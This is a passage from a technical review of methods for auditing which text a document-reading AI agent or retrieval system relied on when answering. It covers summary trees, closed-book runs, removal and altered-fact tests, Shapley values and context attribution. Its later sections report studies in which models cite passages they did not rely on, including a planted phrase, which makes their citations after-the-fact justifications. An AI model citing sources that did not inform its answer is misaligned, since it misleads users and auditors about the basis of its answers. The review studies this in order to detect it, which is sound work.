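MemWalker's small context window limited how much text its prompt could hold. Newer agents have much larger windows, and their prompts usually contain the whole conversation so far. *VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the drug company Roche for documents with many tables and figures. The agent builds its summaries from page images and reads the images again when it answers, within a window of 98,304 tokens.

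VistaTree keeps up to 32 page images by default, removing older ones as the conversation grows. It also keeps the agent's written observations and reasoning, though it may compress them. In the mode that scored best, the agent read about 4.4 complete pages per question, so many answer calls may still contain every page it opened, including useless ones. The same mode begins by listing every leaf in the document with its title and summary, so when the agent answers, the prompt can include a summary of a section that it never opened and that isn't on the displayed path.

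VistaTree also rewrites each node's summary using the summaries of neighbouring nodes, to make similar sections easier to tell apart. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two sections of a clinical report that cover different dose groups but are both summarised as liver function test results. Rewriting raised the score on one of their two benchmarks from 41.9 to 43.2 out of 100. It also lengthened the summaries from 234 to 352 characters on average. A summary that names the dose group might be enough to answer a question about it. Because the rewriting uses neighbouring summaries, a detail in one summary may also have come from a different section.

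*DocAtlas*, an agent developed by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), goes further and changes the tree while it works. It can search the tree, read pages, and write and review notes. Each note records what the agent has found, on which page, and what it still needs to know. The program copies the findings into the smallest section of the tree that covers the page, and later searches use them.

In one setting, DocAtlas also replaces pages the agent has read with short placeholders once the agent has written a note. The answer call may then contain a note about page 40 but not the page itself. Highlighting page 40 would correctly show that the agent had opened it, but the answer would depend on the page only through the note. Wei and colleagues require notes to copy or closely restate the page and name it as the source. This makes errors less likely, but an auditor would still need to compare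 the note with the page.

The notes improve DocAtlas's accuracy. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it answered 71.4% of questions correctly on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Removing any one of the note-taking tool, the review tool or the findings in the tree reduced this to around 68%. At least part of the benefit came from navigation. With the findings in the tree, searches covered all the pages with relevant evidence for 87% of questions, compared with 80% without them.

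Some of the benchmark's questions have no answer in the document. GPT-5.4 handled 75.6% of these correctly when it received the document directly, but only 68.6% as the DocAtlas agent. No passage supports a wrong answer to such a question, so the answer must come from something else. Wei and colleagues suspect that it comes from pages that are only partly relevant, which an agent is more likely to collect the longer it searches.

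### Trees that guide and trees that supply text

The DocAtlas results mix two uses of a tree. The tree can guide the search towards the right passages, and it can supply text that the model reads when it answers. Jayraj and colleagues built NavTree to separate the two. It splits a document into passages of about 100 tokens and arranges them in a tree whose upper nodes contain sentences copied from the passages below. A search program uses the upper nodes to locate passages, but the model that answers receives only the original passages. The search doesn't use a language model, so NavTree isn't a navigating agent, but the same distinction applies to one.

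NavTree was compared with RAPTOR, an earlier system that groups similar passages, has a language model summarise each group, and repeats the process to form a tree. RAPTOR then retrieves the nodes closest to the question, whether summaries or original text (*RAPTOR*, 2024). Summaries made up between 18.5% and 57% of the retrieved nodes across three sets of documents and three search methods.

For 115 questions about QuALITY stories, Jayraj and colleagues found the summary closest to the question and the best-matching passage beneath it. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each text on its own. The model answered 55.7% of the questions correctly from the summary and 50.4% from the passage. Only the summary led to the right answer for 16 questions, and only the passage did for 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The summaries in this test also consisted of extracted sentences.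 The safest conclusion is that a summary was about as good a source of answers as the passage below it.

The result changed when the prompt had room for more text. With 2,000 tokens of retrieved text per question, NavTree answered 76.7% of 2,086 QuALITY questions correctly, and RAPTOR with extracted summaries answered 71.3%. Summaries written by GPT-4o did better in a smaller test of 369 questions. With those summaries, RAPTOR beat NavTree by 7.5 points when the prompt had room for only 256 tokens, but trailed by 4.9 points at 1,024 tokens and 1.1 points at 2,000. Jayraj and colleagues explain that a summary often repeats a passage already in the prompt, which leaves less room for passages from elsewhere.

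That repetition is also a problem for an auditor, because the model can take the answer from either the summary or the leaf. Passing only the leaves to the answer call keeps the summaries out of it, but they still affect which leaves are passed.

Sometimes the summary is the only text that states the answer. The RAPTOR paper includes a test on an invented 2,600-word story. For a question about the story's central theme, the system retrieved a summary containing the words "This story is about the power of human connection". According to the paper, that statement almost directly answers the question but is not explicit anywhere in the story. A display that highlighted a passage of the story would have pointed to the wrong source.

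### Errors in the summaries

A model-written summary can also add something false. The RAPTOR paper describes a manual check of 150 summary nodes that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for 40 stories. Six of them (4%) contained an invented detail. One described two characters as sisters, which had no basis in the text it summarised. The errors did not spread to summaries higher in the tree, and the paper reports no noticeable effect on the answers.

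With six errors in 150 nodes, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. At 4%, an agent that reads ten summaries has about a one in three chance of reading at least one with an error, if errors occur independently (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

The most common errors were mistaken inferences and small additions, possibly from the summarizing model's training data. An addition from training data enters the tree as if it came from the document. The answering model may then repeat it, even if its own training data included nothing about the story.

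Newer studies have not produced a comparable error rate for summary trees, but they suggest that the problem persists. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes a tree of key facts about whole books. An automatic check discarded 4% of the facts at the top of the tree, 13% in the middle and 30% at the bottom. A discarded fact was not necessarily false, but the pattern suggests that an auditor should sample the lower levels of a tree, where the details are.

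In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) had several recent models summarise QuALITY stories at different lengths, then tested how many questions GPT-4.1 mini could answer from the summaries alone. Longer summaries usually helped, but with summaries from some models, accuracy fell as length increased. They suggest inconsistencies or invented details as a possible cause, but did not test this directly.

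Automatic checks won't catch every error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in summaries of conversations, tested language models as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them had difficulty spotting sentences that changed the meaning of what someone had said. If a summary changes "may" to "must" in "the tenant may leave after ninety days", a person might have to catch it.

An error in a summary can help an auditor identify which text the agent relied on. If the summary gives sixty days, clause 14 gives ninety and the agent answers "sixty days", the answer probably came from the summary.

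### Running the question without the passage

The model's memory does not appear in any saved prompt, so the auditor has to test for it by asking the question again with less text. Three runs cover most of the possibilities.

| Run | What the model receives | If the same answer does not come back | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Memory was not enough by itself | Memory could have supplied the answer |
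| Options-only | The question and the answer options | Memory and the wording of the options were not enough together | Either could have supplied it, or the model guessed |
| Summaries-only | The saved answer prompt without any original text from the document | Memory, options and model-written text were not enough together | At least one of these, or a combination, could have supplied it |

The last run is the strictest because, of the other sources, it removes only the rejected leaves. None of the three runs can prove that the model used a particular source. A model that can give the notice period without clause 14 may still have taken it from the clause when it was available, so the same answer without the clause shows only that the clause may have been unnecessary.

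Lucky guesses matter in the options-only run. The QuALITY questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random will get a quarter of them right. If *a* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of options, an estimate of the share that the model could really answer is

*k* = (*a* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

With four options and 40% correct, *k* is 20%, assuming the model guesses evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know the answer. For individual questions, the auditor can shuffle the options and repeat the run. A model guessing at random would choose the right answer three times in a row for fewer than 2% of the questions.

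A model can sometimes guess the answer from the options alone, for instance when one is more detailed than the others. The options can also contain information about the story. In the question about Ro on Mars, the correct option mentions human technology and complicated marriages. A model might identify the story from those details, or match the words to a summary.

The RAPTOR paper reports results by layer for five stories, which give an idea of what a summaries-only run might find. On the first story, the system scored about 58% whether it used only the original passages or only the lowest layer of summaries. On the other four, it scored 5 to 12 points lower with the summaries than with the passages. The percentages imply fewer than 20 questions per story, so one question is worth more than five points. Without a closed-book run on the same questions, nobody can tell how much of the 58%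 came from either kind of text.

The instructions in these runs also affect the result. To control for GPT-4's likely familiarity with Cinderella, the RAPTOR researchers told it to rely only on the retrieved text. When that text left out the end of the story, GPT-4 replied that it could not determine how Cinderella finds a happy ending, though it could almost certainly have answered without the text. An auditor should run the question once with the system's own instructions, to see the model's normal answer, and once with an instruction to give its best guess, to see what answer it can produce.

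### How much models answer from memory

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested Qwen-3 8B on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model answered 58% (116) correctly with five retrieved passages and 22% (44) in a closed-book control with no passages. If all 44 were among the 116, memory could have supplied 38% of the correct answers given with passages. The passages clearly helped, but for a substantial minority of questions, a correct answer is no evidence that the model needed them.

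This system retrieved passages once and then answered, without a document tree. The questions were also about public facts, so the share would probably be lower for private documents. It could be higher for larger models, which tend to store more facts, but Jain and Vedam ran the control only on the small model.

*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with long texts, filtered its questions with a closed-book run. Three models from OpenAI and Google tried all 1,604 questions without the text, and the filter removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly. It probably missed some questions that a model could answer from memory, because the models were told to abstain when unsure and questions that only one model answered correctly stayed in. An auditor who tests a single system should use that system's model for the closed-book run, because another model's memory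 could not have supplied the system's answers.

Having read a book in training, however, does not guarantee that a model can answer detailed questions about it. *CLIPPER* (2025) reports a test in which models judged claims about books given only the title and author. All the models that the researchers planned to train scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and far below their scores with the book's text.

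The QuALITY stories used to test MemWalker, RAPTOR and NavTree come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so models may well have seen them in training. Jayraj and colleagues raised NavTree's accuracy from 85.4% to 93.0% by replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, while keeping the same 2,000 tokens of retrieved text for each of the 369 questions. The larger model may be a better reader, or it may remember more of the stories, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

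Models can also retain text they do not normally reproduce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models trained further on some of an author's books reproduced between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much text word for word from other books by the same author as ordinary GPT-4o did. The books were copyrighted, so the figures do not carry over directly to Project Gutenberg. But a company that trains a model further on its own documents should repeat the closed-book run afterwards, even for documents not in the new training data.

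A model may also already know the answers to questions about company filings, because filings are public and newspapers repeat their main figures. It may know Walmart's operating income, for example, without having memorised the annual report. Asking a model the questions in a financial benchmark without giving it the filings would show how many it can answer unaided.

### Documents the model cannot remember

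Searching the web for copies of a document is a poor way to check whether a model has memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and found that web searches missed much of the memorisation that the models' behaviour revealed. Testing the system on documents that the model can't have seen is more reliable.

The auditor can rule out the model's memory of a lease by writing one with invented names and terms. The RAPTOR story about the writer ruled out memory of its plot in the same way. However, writing enough realistic documents takes time, and invented documents are often shorter and tidier than real ones.

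Swapping the names in an existing document takes less work. The auditor replaces Ro and the other characters' names throughout the story and the question, then rebuilds the tree, because the old summaries would still contain the original names. This should prevent the model from answering from a memory that depends on the names, but it may still recognise the plot. Similarly, the MMLU study found that rewording questions counteracted word-for-word memorisation, but detecting knowledge that a model had picked up from many sources required new material.

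Recent documents are the most realistic choice. The model can't have memorized an annual report published after its training data ends. However, much of a new report repeats the previous one, and a model can estimate this year's revenue fairly well from last year's, so the auditor should choose facts that changed. The test also stops being valid whenever the provider replaces the model with a newer one.

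None of these documents removes general knowledge as a possible source, such as knowledge of the notice periods that leases usually require. A question about an unusual term, such as a 73-day notice period, is a better test because the model is unlikely to produce that number unless it appears in the prompt.

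## Removing, isolating and altering the highlighted passage

An auditor can test a highlighted passage most directly by changing it in the saved prompt of the answer call and running the call again with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The navigating agent takes no further steps, so it can't respond to the change by opening a different leaf, and the result applies only to the answer call.

The auditor can remove the passage, supply it without any other text from the document, or alter the fact in it that the answer repeats.

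### Scoring removal and isolation

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, defined measures for the first two changes. ERASER is a benchmark of seven data sets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. Its measures compare the probability that a model gives to its original answer before and after an edit:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

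Here *x* is the full text, *r* is the highlighted part, and *m* is the probability of the original answer. Suppose a model gives "ninety days" a probability of 0.90 with the full prompt, 0.35 without clause 14, and 0.80 when clause 14 is the only text from the lease. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the answer depended on the clause. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the clause was nearly enough by itself. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the highlighted text is closer to sufficient. A negative score on either measure means the edit made the original answer more probable.

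Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly chosen words. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of many small edits, and 0.058 for random words.

The benchmark also shows why agreement with human highlights cannot replace these tests. On reports of medical trials, one way of ranking words matched the human highlights fairly well (0.506 out of 1) and another hardly at all (0.016). Yet removing the first method's words barely changed the model's confidence (it rose by 0.002), while removing the second method's words lowered it slightly (by 0.046). DeYoung and colleagues still consider the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

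An auditor should compare both scores with a closed-book run. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, build in this comparison by measuring accuracy over many questions and dividing by what the document adds:

keep-only share = (*A*only − *A*none) / (*A*full − *A*none)

removal share = (*A*full − *A*removed) / (*A*full − *A*none)

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly with the full prompt, 35% without the highlighted passages, 80% with those passages alone, and 30% with no text from the document. The document adds 60 points. The highlighted passages alone recover 50 of those points (83%), and removing them from the full prompt loses 55 (92%). When the model can answer most questions without the document, the document adds few points, and dividing by such a small number makes the percentages unstable. An auditor should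 therefore report the four accuracies as well.

### Changing the key fact

A removal test can mislead when the prompt tells the model to answer only from the text, as MemWalker's leaf prompt does. If the answer disappears when the passage is removed, the model may have drawn the answer from the passage, or it may have learned the answer in training and left it out only because the remaining text didn't support it.

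The altered-fact test can separate these cases. The auditor changes "ninety" to "seventy-three" in clause 14 and checks whether the answer follows.

| Answer without clause 14 | Answer when clause 14 says seventy-three | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | "Seventy-three days" | The model took the number from the clause |
| The model declines | "Ninety days" | The clause permitted an answer, but the number came from elsewhere |
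| "Ninety days" | "Seventy-three days" | The model had another source, but followed the clause when the two differed |
| "Ninety days" | "Ninety days" | The answer did not rely on the clause |

Removal alone can easily miss the case in the third row, where the answer didn't need the clause but the clause's content still controlled the answer. This matters a great deal if the clause is ever amended.

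The edit has to be consistent. If clause 14 also gives an example with dates, the auditor must change the dates too. If a summary elsewhere in the prompt still says ninety, the model has two conflicting texts, and an answer of "ninety days" could come from the summary or from memory. A second run with the summary changed as well would help show which. The new value should be plausible, since a model might treat a notice period of nine hundred days as a misprint. The test works best for numbers, dates and names. It would be much harder to use on the question of why Ro changed his mind, because the auditor would have to rewrite a whole conversation and might change other things by accident.

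Altering a fact also produces a more natural prompt than cutting text out. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares four ways of editing the words that seem most important to a classification: rewriting them with an editing model, replacing them with neutral symbols, erasing them, and blocking the model's attention to them. With an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma, the last three often produced inputs unlike those the model normally handles. Models trained for the specific task were less affected. Most tree readers use general instruction-tuned models, so they face the same problem. It is probably smaller when a whole passage is removed, because the prompt still reads normally.

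Trinh and colleagues raise a different objection to removal, which is that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero because the model already learned its content in training. Their example is a documentation page that correctly describes a command in an older version of a programming library. They compared several scoring methods on models before and after further training on relevant documents. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the passage rankings before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its credit whatever the model has already learned.

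For an audit of reliance, though, the low score is correct, because the answer didn't need the passage. It would still be a mistake to treat the passage as irrelevant and stop showing it to users, who may need it to check the answer.

### What happened when researchers removed passages

Jain and Vedam, whose closed-book results appeared above, also edited one of the five retrieved passages in each prompt by removing it, duplicating it, or replacing it with a passage on a related topic that didn't support the answer. Besides HotpotQA, they used 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions also require facts from more than one article. The table shows the share of correct answers.

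| Model and questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 from HotpotQA | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| Qwen-3 8B, 100 from 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.2, 100 from HotpotQA | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

When asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, Qwen-3 8B correctly answered 9,984. Without the passage about Brown County, Kansas, it answered "Unknown".

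On HotpotQA, removing the highlighted passage eliminated about half of Qwen-3 8B's correct answers and about 30% of GPT-5.2's. Without a closed-book run on GPT-5.2, we can't tell whether its smaller loss reflects more memorized knowledge or better use of the other four passages. For Qwen-3 8B, retrieval raised accuracy by 0.36 over the closed-book run, and removing the one passage lowered it by 0.30, so the removal share was about 83% of the gain from retrieval.

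Replacing the passage did about as much damage as removing it. Because replacement keeps the prompt at roughly its original length, this is evidence against the objection that the model was reacting to a shorter prompt.

These numbers probably overstate how much a typical retrieved passage matters, because Jain and Vedam preferred to edit passages that the model said it had used and that came from articles the benchmark lists as evidence. Choosing passages the model said it had used suits an audit, since a highlighted passage is often one the model has named. But an auditor of a private document won't have a list of the correct evidence.

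The system also retrieved its passages in one step, without a tree. The same edits work on the model call in which a tree-reading agent writes its answer, but a summary left in the prompt could make the removed passage look less necessary than it is.

### Placebo edits and repeated runs

Any change to a prompt can change an answer. A placebo edit is a change of the same kind and size to text that shouldn't matter, made to measure how often answers change anyway. For the lease, the auditor could remove a parking clause as long as clause 14, or change the number of parking spaces. If removing the highlighted passage changes 45 of 100 answers and removing the parking clause changes 7, then about 38 of the changes are due to the content of the highlighted passage.

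Duplicating the passage is nearly a placebo, because the second copy adds no information. In the main HotpotQA test, it did not change Qwen-3 8B's accuracy, but unchanged accuracy can hide changes in both directions. Jain and Vedam also ran a smaller check on 60 questions, placing the copy in different positions. When it came directly after the original, accuracy stayed at 0.583 even though four answers (6.7%) changed between right and wrong, so two must have improved and two got worse. If removing the passage also changed four answers in 60, that would therefore not be evidence that the model had relied on it.

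Random sampling adds more noise. Suppose a model answers "ninety days" in 80% of runs, with or without clause 14. If the auditor runs each version once, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that exactly one of the two answers is "ninety days", which would wrongly suggest that the clause affected the answer.

Repeated runs solve this but take more computation. In the earlier example of 19 runs out of 20 with the clause and 6 out of 20 without it, the difference is 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. Twenty runs of each version are enough to detect a large effect on one question, but not a small one. To assess the whole system, an auditor should spread the runs over many questions. Using 200 questions and one run of each version per question, Jain and Vedam estimated the effect of removal at 30 points, with a 95% interval from 22.5 to 37.5.

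Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero removes most sampling noise. The model can still be sensitive to irrelevant edits, so a placebo edit is still necessary. Another option is to read the probability of the original answer, as in the ERASER measures. That takes one call per version, but some commercial services don't supply the probabilities, and a fall in the probability of "ninety days" may only mean that the model is now more likely to write "90 days".

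Some researchers have tried to make edited text familiar to the model by retraining it on texts with pieces missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the results then describe the retrained model, not the one in use. This method also cannot distinguish a wrong explanation from a data set that repeats the same information, and repetition is a problem for the simpler removal test too.

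### Two passages with the same fact

Jain and Vedam found 51 HotpotQA questions for which the system had retrieved at least two of the listed supporting passages. They removed two of these passages separately, then together. The separate removals lowered the average score for overlap with the correct answer by 0.205 and 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the separate effects combined.

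In seven cases (13.7%), neither removal alone made the answer wrong, but removing both did. In one of them, the model had to name a book series, and the prompt contained an article about *Animorphs* and another about a book in that series. The model named the right series when it had either article and a different series when it had neither.

Jain and Vedam call such cases "strong complementary", but the passages were substitutes, since either was enough on its own. These are real examples of the twice-stated rent problem, and removing one passage at a time would have missed all seven.

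Shapley values are the standard way to divide credit in this situation. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation adds the passages to the prompt one at a time, records how much each one raises the probability of the answer, and averages over every possible order. For two passages A and B, there are two orders, so A's value is

φ(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

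where *v* is the probability of the original answer with the passages in brackets.

Take the lease that states the monthly rent both in clause 4 and in a table on the first page. Suppose the model assigns the correct rent a probability of 0.10 with neither passage, 0.85 with either one alone, and 0.90 with both. Removing one passage lowers the probability by only 0.05. The Shapley value of clause 4 is ½ (0.85 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.40. The table also gets 0.40, and together they account for the full gain of 0.80.

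Now suppose the tenant asks for the total annual cost. To calculate it, the model needs both the rent in clause 4 and the service charge in clause 7.

| | Rent, stated twice | Annual cost, needing two clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither passage | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With only one of them, whichever it is | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Effect of removing one | 0.05 | 0.80 |
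| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values are the same whether either passage alone is enough or the model needs both. They detect redundant evidence that single removals miss, but they do not distinguish an alternative source from an essential one. An auditor who reports them should also report the four probabilities used to calculate them.

Repetition reduces the value of each copy further. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this as an advantage when a company pays the writers of source documents, because it rewards those who contribute something new. It can be misleading in an audit, though, because if four passages state the rent and any one is enough, each gets about a quarter of the credit. A passage that is the only source for another part of the answer could then rank above all four.

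The computation required also grows quickly with the number of passages. Five passages have 32 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) concludes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that needs much less computation. A language model judges how well each source supports each key point of an answer, and a program calculates Shapley values from those judgements. The method handles overlap between sources sensibly, but it gives credit for supporting the answer, so a post-rationalised citation could receive full credit even if the model did not rely on it.

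For most audits, it is enough to search the saved prompt for every passage that states or implies the answer, remove them all together, and then restore each one on its own. With four such passages, this takes five extra calls, while testing every combination would take fifteen.

### Estimating many removals at once

That procedure depends on the auditor recognising the relevant passages. When a prompt contains hundreds of sentences, a program can look for those passages by removing text at random.

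Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this problem context attribution. They study what they call contributive attribution, which looks for reliance and not support. Their method keeps the original answer fixed and works as follows:

1. Include or leave out each sentence of the context at random, with equal probability.
2. Measure the probability *p* of the original answer with the remaining sentences.
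3. Repeat this, usually between 32 and 256 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from the list of sentences included.

The formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v* is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and *w* is the sentence's score. The left-hand side, the logit, stretches the scale so that a probability near 0 or 1 doesn't limit the fit. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most scores to zero. This lets the program estimate more scores than it has measurements, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for a response.

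Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores against real removals in two ways. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the answer's probability. They also made new random removals and used a rank correlation to check whether the scores ordered them correctly. On three data sets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. It also matched or beat removing each sentence separately, which requires one run per sentence.

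Another advantage of random removal over single removal is that it sometimes removes both copies of a repeated fact. In the rent example, a linear fit to all four combinations, without LASSO's penalty, would give clause 4 and the table a score of 2.2 each, identifying both as important. But it would also predict that removing only one lowers the logit by 2.2, when the real fall is about 0.5, because a linear formula can't represent redundancy.

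Later methods estimate the effects of removal with fewer runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes how to approximate the effect of removing one passage by reusing calculations between runs, testing large blocks of text before smaller ones, or running a smaller model in place of the one under study. Using a smaller model is risky for an audit because it may have memorized different facts.

Other researchers use attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, and averaging over all of them is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, the average performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 but poorly for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

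*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore trains a method, AT2, to learn which attention heads to trust. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Once trained, AT2 can score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run. On both tests against real removals, it performed about as well as using many removals to fit a new formula for each answer, and better than average attention or gradients. But AT2 also adds up separate scores, so it has the same difficulty with redundancy. It also needs the model's internal weights, which rules out most commercial models.

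*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image, which is relevant to agents such as VistaTree that read pages as images. The method was trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which an auditor would most want explained.

A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed very slightly, so it can underestimate the effect of a large change such as deleting a passage. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) supplement the gradient with information about how it changes in random directions. They prove that this method can estimate the effect of removing each passage individually, within a chosen error, without needing more runs as the number of passages grows. The proof assumes that the model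 responds smoothly enough to the gradual suppression of parts of the text.

Liaw and colleagues' experiment is much more modest than the theorem. It used a model with a billion parameters and one prompt of twelve paragraphs, only one of which stated the colour that a ceramic coating turns when heated. They measured the exact effect of removing that paragraph and estimated the effects of removing the other eleven. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that removing all twelve in turn might have been faster. Even a perfect estimate of single removals would miss the seven redundant cases in the HotpotQA test.

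A third approach compares whole output distributions. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove each sentence once and measure how far the model's predictions shift at every word of the original answer. This captures changes that the probability of the chosen words alone would miss. They report average accuracy about 10.7% higher than earlier methods, at up to three times the speed. They counted a result as accurate when the top-scoring sentence was one that the data set lists as evidence, which mainly tests whether the sentence supports the answer rather than whether the model relied on it. However, they also found that removing the top-scoring sentence caused the largest fall in the answer's likelihood.

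None of these studies used a tree reader. The closest, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), treats every item in an agent's record before a chosen action as a possible cause. It removes one item at a time and measures the average fall in the log-probability of each word in that action. For a tree reader, the items would include summaries, notes and rejected leaves as well as the highlighted passage. An auditor could use any of these methods to identify likely sources, then confirm the most important ones with real removals and placebo edits.

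### Testing only the evidence an agent adopted

In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that gathers its own evidence from chest X-rays rather than documents. The agent estimates the probability that an image shows a condition such as an enlarged heart. Before deciding, it can call a separate tool that returns a score and sometimes marks a region of the image. The program then combines the score with the agent's estimate.

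The agent adopted evidence from the tool in 77 of 200 cases. Huang and colleagues masked the region in those cases and ran the agent again. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the evidence was integral to the agent's decisions.

The result is weaker than it appears because the test had no placebo, and some of the change may therefore come from masking any part of the image. In a separate test of the tool alone, masking expert-marked regions lowered its score by 0.133 and masking random regions lowered it by 0.084, so most of the drop was not specific to the right region. Masking the region the tool itself had chosen did not lower the score at all, because the tool found another. Huang and colleagues also describe the evidence score in their best version of the agent as non-visual,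 which makes it unclear how masking a region changed the result.

Testing only the adopted cases also limits the conclusion, because it leaves out the other 123, in which the agent may have relied on parts of the image that it never reported. If masking had no effect on those, the average change over all 200 cases would be only 0.011. The adopted cases were also harder than average, since the agent's Brier score for the full set was lower, at 0.403.

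An audit of RIT-RAG that removed only the sections the model listed as used would have the same limitation. It could show that the listed sections mattered, but the auditor would also have to remove unlisted sections to check whether the list was complete.

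## Whether the passage was chosen to fit an answer the model already had

A removal test can show that an answer didn't need the highlighted passage, but not why the system highlighted it. One possible reason is post-rationalisation, as in the Berlin example, where a model already knows the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees.

While navigating the tree, an agent can choose a passage to fit an answer it already has. For example, an agent that expects a notice period of ninety days can open "Termination", find that number in clause 14 and answer. An agent with no expectation could leave the same path, but the first agent may be more likely to stop there and miss a schedule that changes the period.

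Most of the evidence on post-rationalisation comes from systems that retrieve a few passages and cite them by number, not from tree readers.

### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised the first test for post-rationalised citations. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to a prompt should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, on real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia.

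The model received five passages of about 100 tokens each and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a phrase that had a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered passage for that phrase. They assumed that if a passage contains the phrase but no relevant facts, the model has no good reason to cite it.

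| Passage that received the phrase | Cases prepared | Share in which the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% (116 of 936) |
| One the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers that repeated the original phrase. For random passages, that was 936 of the 1,344 cases. If Wallat and colleagues calculated the 57% the same way, it amounts to 36% to 40% of all 702 cases.

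The claim in the paper's abstract that answers often lack faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations" overstates the finding. The figure is the share of altered prompts in which a planted phrase attracted a citation, for the kind of passage where this happened most. It doesn't measure how often the model post-rationalises its citations in ordinary prompts. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so the new citation may sometimes have appeared alongside the original.

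Cohere's standard prompt makes the result harder to interpret because it has the model write an answer without citations and then write it again with them. The citations therefore come after the answer whether or not the passages informed it.

### Repeating the test with a control

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and subtracted the result:

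attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. For each sentence, they planted its four consecutive words with the most letters. They then found the sentence in the new answer that was most similar to the original and checked which passage it cited.

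In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

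The table shows the results for passages that the system had retrieved but the model had not cited.

| Questions | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
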